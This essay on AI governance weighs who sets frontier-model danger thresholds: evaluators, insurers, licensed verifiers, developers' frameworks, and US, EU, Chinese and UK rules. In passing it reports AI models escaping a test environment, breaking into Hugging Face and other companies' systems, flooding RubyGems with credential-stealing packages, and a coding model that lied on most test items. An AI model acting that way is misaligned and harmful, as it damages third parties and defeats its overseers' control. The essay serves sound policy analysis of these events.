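A developer can choose an evaluator it expects to like. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compared this with financial auditing, where having lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be a conflict of interest.

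METR can answer part of this. It takes no money from the companies, it disclosed the ties itself, and it has published weaknesses it found in Anthropic's security. Anthropic also gave up its veto before METR had written anything, so it can't suppress an embarrassing report without breaking a public promise. But none of this gives METR any authority. If METR concluded that a model was too dangerous, Anthropic could still release it or end the arrangement. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

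The choice of evaluator matters even when every evaluator is honest and equally skilled. Suppose five evaluators all estimate a model's risk of catastrophe at 3.5%, but the highest risk they would accept is 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% respectively. A developer that knows their views can guarantee approval by hiring one of the last two. If someone else picked the evaluator at random, the chance of approval would be 40%. Giving the evaluators better access wouldn't settle their disagreement, because it is about how much risk is acceptable.

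### Licensed private regulators

A government could keep private evaluators but take over deciding what they enforce. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposed this in April 2023, five months before Anthropic's policy took effect. The government would set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators that could show they achieve it. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators, which would write detailed requirements, monitor compliance and penalize violations. Competition would reward regulators that found better or cheaper methods.

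Hadfield and Clark started from much the same premise as Schmidt, that legislatures and regulators lack the technical knowledge to write good rules for AI. But they did not conclude that companies should write the rules themselves, because many of the choices involve trade-offs between values, and they thought democratic governments should make those. Clark worked at Anthropic and Hadfield listed OpenAI among her affiliations, so people with ties to the leading developers had published an alternative to self-regulation, designed for governments that knew less than the companies, before the first framework appeared. This is evidence against the necessity claim, though the paper proposed a system for producing rules and contained no thresholds of its own.

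A government could compare two regulators of self-driving cars by counting crashes, but there is no similar count for frontier AI. Officials would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which requires some of the expertise they are assumed to lack. They might still find it easier to examine a few regulators than every new model. For example, they could give each would-be regulator a set of models with planted dangers and see how many each one finds.

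American legislators have taken up a version of the idea, calling the licensed bodies independent verification organizations. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers to audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose approval would help a company defend itself in court. A California bill that would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits failed, and Virginia has told a state commission to study the model.

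Under these plans, developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, as AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out. A strict verifier could lose customers to a lenient one, so competition might lower standards. Supporters can reply that the state could withdraw a lenient verifier's license, but that threat is weak if the leniency shows up only after a disaster. It would be simpler for the state to collect the fees and assign the verifiers itself, which requires no technical knowledge of AI.

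### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers prefers mandatory liability insurance for developers. An insurer that underestimates a danger risks its own capital, while a verifier that does so may lose only some of its reputation. The insurer therefore has a reason to investigate carefully and to charge less when a developer reduces the risk.

Suppose that a catastrophe would cost $500 billion and that a developer's models have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing it each year. Before the insurer's costs and profit, full coverage would cost $500 million a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would save the developer $250 million a year in premiums, so the developer would pay for any such safeguard that cost less than that.

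The incentive shrinks if insurers can't cover the whole loss. If they could pay at most $10 billion, the premium would be $10 million and the safeguard would lower it by only $5 million. A developer that cared only about money would reject the $50 million safeguard, even though it would prevent $250 million of expected harm each year. The government could insure the rest and charge for it, but officials would have to estimate the danger themselves.

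Insurers usually set prices from records of past losses, but no such records exist for AI catastrophes. They would have to rely on dangerous-capability evaluations and on people who can interpret them, so they would compete with UK AISI, METR and the developers for the same specialists. Insurers would have more leverage than UK AISI or METR, though, if the law barred uninsured developers from training frontier models. They could then make full access a condition of coverage, and a developer that refused every insurer's terms would have to stop training those models.

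## Developers with the same knowledge who wrote different rules

In 2023 no insurer or regulator could make a developer stop training a dangerous model, so each company chose whether to promise to stop. If models, testing staff and knowledge of threats were enough to produce a frontier safety framework, companies with all three should have written similar frameworks at about the same time.

### When each company published

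The table starts with GPT-4, the most capable model when it came out in March 2023. Deciding which later models came close to the best of their time takes some judgment.

| Developer | At or near the frontier with | First framework | Promise to stop (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 | December 2023 | Development and release |
| Anthropic | Claude 2, July 2023 | September 2023 | Development and release |
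| Google DeepMind | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | May 2024 | Development and release |
| Meta | Llama 3.1, July 2024 | February 2025 | Development and release |
| Microsoft | OpenAI's models from 2023; its own MAI-1-preview, August 2025 | February 2025 | Development and release |
| Amazon | Nova Pro, December 2024 | February 2025 | Release only |
| xAI | Grok 3, February 2025 | Draft February 2025, full version August 2025 | Release only |
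| DeepSeek | R1, January 2025 | None by October 2025 | — |

The last column follows METR's comparison of the frameworks. All these promises were voluntary, and Anthropic dropped its own in February 2026.

Anthropic published its framework about two months after releasing Claude 2, while OpenAI published one nine months after releasing a stronger model. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in February 2025, the deadline companies had accepted at the Seoul summit, although they had reached the frontier at different times and Microsoft had not yet released a large model of its own. xAI met that deadline only with a draft made up largely of placeholders, as Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, and finished the document six months late.

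Expertise explains the first two developers' rules better than the later ones. Anthropic and OpenAI had both paid weapons specialists to question their models before publishing their rules, so they had relevant test results. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the same month, and it's hard to believe that they all finished learning what they needed at the same time.

DeepSeek had a model close to the frontier but no framework. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counted thirteen organizations with frameworks in October 2025, and the only Chinese one was Shanghai AI Lab. DeepSeek is a weaker test case than Meta because outsiders know little about whether it had staff who could test for dangerous capabilities.

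### The same biological risk, with different consequences

Anthropic and OpenAI set their lower biology thresholds in nearly the same place. Both thresholds concern a model that significantly helps people with basic technical training make a known type of biological or chemical weapon. The similarity may reflect shared knowledge, since both companies had consulted biologists. It may also reflect copying. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track.

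The companies' rules differ much more at the next threshold, where a model could help experts develop a new and far more dangerous weapon. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development, as it does at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company would extend its existing protections to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and share policy recommendations with governments. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry do more, which would probably include security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model, but it doesn't promise to do this alone.

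A virologist could help either company find out whether a model had reached this threshold. Virology doesn't determine whether the company should then stop.

Developers also disagree about what to compare a model with, so they could agree on the numbers and still reach opposite conclusions. Suppose that 1% of untrained attackers could make a weapon with the tools of 2021, and that 5% could do so with any one of three equally capable new models. Against OpenAI's 2021 baseline, each model adds four percentage points. According to Williams and colleagues, Meta's framework treats a model as critical only if the attack could not happen without that particular model, though they add that it is unclear how Meta applies this test. Read literally, the test would make none of the three models critical, because attackers could use either of the other two instead.

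The developers also chose different risks to cover. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind published a version of its own framework that covers harmful manipulation. Anthropic removed its references to cyber operations in February 2026, as GovAI points out, though these had never been a formal category. Six weeks later, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability. The company evidently knew enough to recognize the danger and was willing to act on it, but it had not written a threshold that required it to.

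### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from that May, publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, drops this commitment and separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every developer should do.

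Anthropic kept the protections it already had. It added risk reports, due every three to six months, and a public list of safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". It still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress into one year. The first is when Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also said that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

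The promise had been getting weaker for some time. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. Collman, Rogero and Brewer compared five developers' frameworks in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* and found that only Anthropic had ever made this commitment, and that the company had since removed it.

Anthropic says it wrote version 3.0 because of a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer stopped to add safeguards while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Sofi, 2026, *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*).

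Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a fuller account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that models would reach the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the required security in that time without something close to a pause, possibly for years. The old policy therefore gave staff a strong incentive to conclude that a model had not reached a threshold. Karnofsky felt this pressure himself, though he doesn't think it led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgments.

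Anthropic still had its expertise when it made the change, and what it had learned may have contributed. In May 2025 it strengthened its protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from biological and similar weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone" and thinks a company that paused there would seem to be raising a false alarm. In 2023, he and METR had expected tests to give clearer answers.

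After this discovery, Anthropic could have treated its uncertainty about whether its model was dangerous as a reason to stop. It decided against this because of what it expected its competitors to do, which it could not learn from testing its own models. GovAI first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but came to see it as more honest than a promise Anthropic was unlikely to keep.

### Clauses about competitors

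Version 3.0 extended an idea that was already spreading. At least six of the thirteen organizations that Williams and colleagues examined had frameworks that explicitly or implicitly made competitors' models a factor in judging risk. Such a clause could let a developer weaken its safeguards after a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones.

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed this only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 the company broadened the clause to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. OpenAI's first framework had no such clause, but its second, in April 2025, did. Google DeepMind added one in February 2025 and removed its main sentence in September, keeping a narrower provision about security.

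OpenAI reasons that a competitor's unprotected model raises the danger to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. The company would first have to confirm rigorously that a competitor had released such a model. It could then relax its safeguards only if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it would have to announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

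This is reasonable for an attacker who can choose between two equally capable models, since blocking one of them achieves little. It works less well for accidental harms. Williams and colleagues give the example of bad health advice, which harms more people as more people use the model. If a competitor with 10 million users has weak safeguards and a developer with 500 million users relaxes its own to nearly the same level, about fifty times as many people are exposed to weak safeguards.

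To apply these clauses, a company would also need to know what a competitor's model can do and how well its safeguards work, which it may not know because competitors keep much of this secret. Expertise about its own models might help the company judge evidence about a competitor's model but would not supply that evidence. The clauses therefore seem to reflect worry about competition more than confidence in what developers know.

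### Opposite decisions in August 2026

Within days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI reached different conclusions about pausing. On August 14, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On August 18, OpenAI disclosed the two-week halt in training described earlier. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had never paused any development over safety concerns until then.

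OpenAI accepted extra computing use and a delay in training. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

The difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions could partly reflect different evidence. Each company knew most about its own models, and OpenAI's had escaped from a test environment, whereas Anthropic had accidentally given its models internet access. But OpenAI's slowdown does weaken the claim that competition rules out a unilateral pause. Karnofsky had predicted in February that no frontier developer's own policy would lead it to pause or slow down significantly. OpenAI did slow down, but only briefly, releasing Astra 16 days after the announcement.

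### What else could explain the differences

Public pledges best explain the timing of the later frameworks. In July 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon promised the White House that they would test models for dangers such as biological and cyber misuse, but only Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks that year. The Seoul deadline had a more visible effect, though some of the companies that signed up still had no framework long after it passed.

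Beliefs about catastrophe better explain why Anthropic went first and initially promised the most. Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea, wanted the policies to push companies to develop safeguards urgently, to test practices that laws could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He was writing more than two years later as an Anthropic employee, so his account is imperfect evidence of what the company wanted in 2023. Still, the promise to keep enough money for a pause suggests that the policy wasn't only for show.

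Employees' beliefs may also have affected OpenAI's decision to pause in 2026. Several senior people who worked on safety and ethics had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without the pause. If he is right, the risk of losing staff can give a company a reason to follow its rules even if its leaders would rather continue.

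The evidence that companies wrote rules to **forestall a law** is mixed. This motive could explain why they would publish rules that nobody required, and why they might weaken them once strict regulation looked unlikely. Version 3.0 came at such a time, but Karnofsky says the poor prospects for regulation were not new and did not prompt it. Anthropic also endorsed California's Senate Bill 53, which a company trying to prevent any law would not do. But a company might still prefer a law based on what it already does. Karnofsky had hoped that companies' practices would become a minimum for regulation, and he found that officials were much more willing to require what developers were already doing.

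Just before Senate Bill 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than its voluntary policy and without binding safeguards. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for Californian and European law in May. Anthropic says it wants its main policy to focus on the worst risks instead of covering every legal duty. It knew the same things when it wrote both documents, so a difference in knowledge can't explain why it promised more in the one nobody could enforce.

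Reputation could explain why a company would publish a rule and then not let it block a release. xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. It argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, although Gallagher thinks dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on its own. A later model scored 49%, just under the limit. xAI had the coding model and its test result, so it knew enough to apply its own rule.

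Developers set the thresholds, even when public bodies knew more about the danger, because **no agency had the authority to do so**. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 193 member states and inspectors with legal powers, but, as Sofi points out, it cannot make an AI company submit its tests for review. No agency could settle a dispute in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity, so OpenAI decided what its own framework meant. Critics said the framework required safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

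Like expertise, this last cause can't explain the differences between companies. No American developer faced such an agency in 2023, so its absence can't be why Anthropic published seventeen months before Amazon.

### Could expertise make rules possible without causing them?

A defender of the expertise explanation can accept that beliefs, pledges and competition determined who wrote the rules, when, and how strictly, and still argue that useful rules were possible only because developers had people who understood the models. Comparing the leading developers can't refute this argument, because they all had that expertise. OpenAI's handling of Astra supports it, since the company couldn't have acted on its cyber threshold without being able to test whether that threshold had been reached.

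Companies further from the frontier provide a better test. G42, an Emirati company, set a threshold for models that would help someone with only introductory biology experience develop a biological weapon. Magic, a coding startup, set one for models that would let a non-expert make a pandemic agent, before it had detailed tests for this. It promised to develop those tests with outside experts before deploying a frontier model. But GovAI notes that many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so these examples show only that writing a threshold took little expertise once another company had published one.

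The rules also produced some of the expertise. Karnofsky says the policy's requirement for strong protection was largely why Anthropic's researchers prioritized the classifiers that now protect its models from jailbreaks. He doubts that the company would otherwise have got so many teams to cooperate on the work. Some of what Anthropic knew about safeguards by 2026 therefore came from its 2023 commitment to build protections it did not yet know how to build.

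## What governments wrote once they could test

The British government encouraged AI developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). It did not write any rules itself at the time. UK AISI was testing unreleased models by February 2024, and its American counterpart signed its first access agreements that August. If governments had left the rules to developers because they lacked access, we would expect them to have written more of the rules since then.

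The table shows how five official texts from 2025 and 2026 divide the work.

| Text | Who drafted it | Who sets the danger thresholds | Who tests | Who can refuse a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Independent experts, with comments from developers and others | Each developer, for risks the code names | The developer, normally with outside evaluators; the European Commission can also test | The Commission, under the EU's AI Act |
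| California's SB 53 | The legislature, after a report by academics | Each developer, though the law defines a catastrophe | The developer | Nobody, but the state can sue a developer that breaks its own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | The legislature, then the governor in negotiation with it | Each developer, as in California | The developer | Nobody, but the state can seek fines |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | State cybersecurity bodies, with research institutes and companies | Nobody; it has only general risk levels | It assigns no tester | Nobody under the framework; other rules let officials keep a chatbot from the public |
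| US executive order of June 2026 | The White House | The director of the NSA, for hacking only | Government agencies | Nobody under the order, but the Commerce Department has used export controls |

### California and New York

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The developer has to describe how it sets its capability thresholds, but the law doesn't set any itself. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 would have let Anthropic drop its promise to pause even if the promise had been in such a framework.

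The legislature itself defined a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. That threshold is much lower than the one in OpenAI's framework, which covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Legislators didn't need to test a model to set their threshold.

California had no institute testing unreleased models when it wrote the law. In 2024 its legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. One of his objections was that the bill did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI's capabilities were heading, which gives the expertise explanation some support.

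Newsom then asked three academics to lead a study. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended "trust but verify". The state would require developers to publish information, which would put their expertise to use, and independent parties would check their claims. The report drew on existing research, simulations and the history of other industries, such as energy. SB 53 followed its advice on publication but did not require outside checks.

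New York's law had a similar history. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing any model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to remove the ban through amendments based largely on California's law. According to Bommasani and colleagues, an earlier version of the bill also required annual outside audits, but the final law does not. New York is stricter than California in some ways, since developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. The law takes effect in January 2027.

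Both legislatures had passed a ban without seeing an unreleased model, which is evidence against the necessity claim. Courts often decide whether a company took unreasonable risks, with expert witnesses to help them. This weakens the objection that "unreasonable risk" is only a placeholder until someone who understands the models says which risks are unreasonable.

SB 53 also leaves developers in control of much of what the state learns. They send California's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal models, but they choose which assessments to do. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) points out that a developer can therefore tell the state less by studying the risk less thoroughly. The attack on Hugging Face might not have been reportable, because the law counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death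 or injury. That public accident, rather than a government test, has since prompted California to order its officials to recommend a wider definition.

### What the European code adds

The EU's code is more demanding. Independent experts led the drafting, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show some other way that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

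The code specifies some of the content that California leaves open. Signatories have to assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework three months before the code came out, but as a signatory it has to assess manipulation anyway. The code also calls for developers to report test results for a model that is "fully elicited", meaning the testers have drawn out everything it can do. A developer can't satisfy this by testing a model that refuses dangerous questions.

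Developers still decide how much risk is acceptable. Each signatory defines its own risk tiers, based on what a model can do, and explains why it chose them. It promises to go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by that standard. Like SB 53, the code requires developers to follow their own frameworks, but it also requires those frameworks to cover certain risks and include a rule for stopping.

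Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against these developers. It can demand information, test a model itself, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it, or recall it. In principle, the Commission could use these powers to reject a threshold that a developer set too high.

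The experts finished the code more than a year before the Commission could compel access to any model, so the code's detail didn't come from such access. They did have the developers' published frameworks to work from. METR lists passages of the code and of SB 53 alongside matching parts of those frameworks. This fits the head-start claim, since developers wrote first and officials could adapt the result. But it also means officials could get much of the developers' expertise by reading the frameworks.

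The Act also has gaps. Its definition of a serious incident, written before the drafters added rules for general-purpose models, covers harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property and the environment. LawAI explains that "property" here seems to mean physical objects, which would exclude most hacking. The Commission's guidelines and the code both add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds the courts. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but not a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials.

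It is also unclear how far the Act applies to a model that a company uses only internally. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, after the incident had begun but before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, which made it easier to argue that the Act applied. An attack by internal models alone might not have been reportable.

### China's framework

China's national framework came from the state. The country's computer emergency response center led the work on version 2.0, guided by the internet regulator and helped by research institutes and companies. A national standards committee released it in September 2025. It covers the misuse of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the possibility that people lose control of AI. It proposes five levels of risk, based on where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has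 spread.

Chinese officials wrote about catastrophic risk before most of the leading companies they oversee did, whereas in the United States the companies wrote first. But the officials could learn from American frameworks, and Chinese companies took part in the drafting.

The framework is voluntary guidance, and its five levels don't specify which test result would make a model too dangerous to release, so it doesn't show that officials could have written a detailed threshold. China's binding rules are older than the framework. Since 2023, companies have had to register many generative AI services and assess their security before offering them to the public, mainly so that the state can control the content the services generate. The government could already keep a chatbot off the market, so lack of authority can't explain why its rules for catastrophic risk are so general.

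### Secret tests and export controls in Washington

The US government required some reporting before it had any formal access agreements, and dropped that requirement after it had begun testing models. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. The American institute had begun testing models before release by the time President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

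On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that brought the government back into testing by directing security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability. If a model's hacking ability passes a threshold, the government asks its developer for access up to 30 days before the model is first released to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Outside evaluators have often had a week or less.

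The order makes the NSA director responsible for both setting the standard and deciding whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outside expert to catch a mistake. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centers, which don't depend on developers for money. The same objection could be made to OpenAI's framework, because the company's leadership both adopts the standard and decides whether a model meets it.

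On June 12, ten days after Trump's order, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models under export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Trump's order had stated that it did not create a licensing requirement, but an October analysis in Lawfare described the result as a de facto licensing system.

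The security agencies had not finished their test when Anthropic withdrew the models. The government could therefore stop a release without first deciding, in general terms, what made a model too dangerous. Its authority came from trade law, and using it required no particular expertise in AI. This is a problem for any version of the expertise explanation in which governments didn't act because they knew too little.

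However, CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, had been testing Anthropic's models for almost two years, so officials may have had good evidence that they kept secret. Acting without a published standard still causes problems, whether the reason is secrecy or ignorance. Anthropic can't design its next model to meet a threshold it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether the government was right to block the models or right to let them return 19 days later.

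The White House finished the test by its August deadline. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that it did so days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. The White House official gave no details of how the government would measure models or report the results. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, stressed that developers could decline to take part, though after what happened in June, a developer might not have felt free to decline. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

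The government wrote its own threshold for hacking, which fits the expertise explanation because the NSA knows as much about cyberattacks as anyone. The government could also get access to the models. But urgency probably mattered too, as it did with cryptography, because models had recently broken into real companies.

For everything else, the administration relied on the companies. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". It asks for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, Axios, 2026) concluded that the accord formalized self-regulation as Washington's response to a series of alarming safety failures.

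The officials who defended this approach mainly gave reasons other than their own lack of knowledge. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, thought people were exaggerating the danger and told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, warned about competition from China and said companies had a responsibility to make AI safe (Saunders, *AIPolitics 29*, 2026). Both men could have held these views no matter how well the government understood the models.

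### Britain's best practice

UK AISI has tested AI models more closely and for longer than most governments, but it has no rules to enforce. In its October 2026 statement on technical best practice, AISI said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wants to work with the companies and other experts to develop practices that could later inform formal technical standards. It thinks new controls are urgent because risks now appear while developers are still building a model, and existing practices have not kept up.

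Together, the government institutes have written mostly about how to test. Their international network has ten members, including Britain, the United States and the EU. It completed its first guidance on good practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Such guidance makes results easier to compare, but a government that follows it still has to decide which results should stop a release.

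Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, went a little further on November 30, calling for an international agreement under which developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts would check how they manage risk. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) said UK AISI would publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting. For now, Burnham was asking the companies to cooperate and offering to evaluate their models.

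### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

The most detailed recent proposal for taking control of thresholds away from developers came from Amodei (2026), who heads an AI developer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published the same day as Burnham's announcement, proposed five principles for legislation. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post, describes them in more detail. Developers would have to assess the risk of every frontier model from the start of training or internal use. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. A qualified agency would block models that reached a capability threshold without adequate safeguards, and could stop a training run as well as a release.

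The remaining principle is a speed limit, which would require a developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of what Amodei wants the law to require. The difference is consistent with the company's argument that it can't slow down much more than its competitors.

VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. The accusation is plausible because Anthropic is one of the leaders and compliance costs can hurt smaller rivals more. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while one with $100 million spends 20%. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote that the concern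 in Amodei's earlier essay in September might be genuine, but noted that Amodei's company was winning the race it proposed to slow.

A bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, gives the charge more support than the essay does. According to The Next Web, the bill would have required no license for evaluators, let the government block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was imprecise and that it would rewrite it. Sacks objected that the bill, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, would eventually apply to much of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). California avoids most of that problem by applying its main duties only to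 developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Amodei's November essay gives Anthropic less protection. He wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not shield companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), who considers Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate, strongly agreed with both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. An agency with these powers could also stop Anthropic's training runs. It might still rely heavily on Anthropic for information, as McCarty's model predicts, so officials would need their own testers to avoid a milder form of capture.

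OpenAI published its own essay the same day, calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes. Parekh points out that the essay did not mention a role for government or a means of enforcement. The two companies have similar expertise but disagree about who should enforce the rules, so expertise alone does not lead developers to favor self-regulation.

### Which predictions held

New knowledge takes time to become law, so a missing rule in 2024 would prove little. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei compared legislators to a wise but very slow tree. He also admitted that nobody had known exactly what form AI's dangers would take, which would have made good laws hard to design even if politicians had wanted them. His account suggests that legislators lacked both political will and knowledge, and that developers lacked some of that knowledge too.

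But the delays don't correspond to access. California went from commissioning its report to signing SB 53 in about a year, without testing any unreleased models. Britain had been testing such models for 33 months by November 2026 and still had no binding rules for their developers and no risk thresholds. The knowledge-gap theory predicted more detailed rules after access. The American hacking test fits that prediction better, though it is voluntary and its contents are secret.

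The theory of management-based regulation was more accurate. Europe, California and New York all require or expect developers to write their own plans, as Coglianese and Lazer would recommend for a danger that is hard to measure. The checks are strongest in Europe, where the Commission can test models and reject a plan. It has had those powers for only four months, so it is too early to expect it to have replaced developers' thresholds with its own.

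The evidence that developers wrote their own rules to forestall a law is mixed. The White House accepted a voluntary agreement after a summer of break-ins, which fits that theory if the companies' promises were enough to satisfy the White House. But Amodei, who signed the agreement, called it only "a start" and asked for legislation two months later. As with Anthropic's support for SB 53, he may have wanted a law that suits the company rather than no law.

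Trump's return to office in January 2025 is also a rough version of the test suggested earlier, in which officials closer to the developers' outlook take power. If McCarty's model is right, developers should then have invested more in their own rules, but OpenAI and Anthropic both weakened parts of theirs. This fits the forestalling theory better, though the evidence is weak because the administration was hostile to Anthropic and several other companies published their first frameworks in 2025.

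Congress may soon provide another test case. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, and senators are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects that any such law would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. CAISI could help legislators draft the bill's thresholds, but better test results would not give them the two-thirds majorities they need to override the veto.

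## How regulators of aircraft, banks and drugs rely on firms' knowledge

Long before AI, governments regulated industries they understood poorly. American aviation officials let Boeing's employees approve much of Boeing's own work, bank supervisors let large banks estimate their own risks, and drug regulators judge medicines from trials that manufacturers run. In each case the law required firms to satisfy a regulator that could reject their work.

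### Boeing's employees as the regulator's deputies

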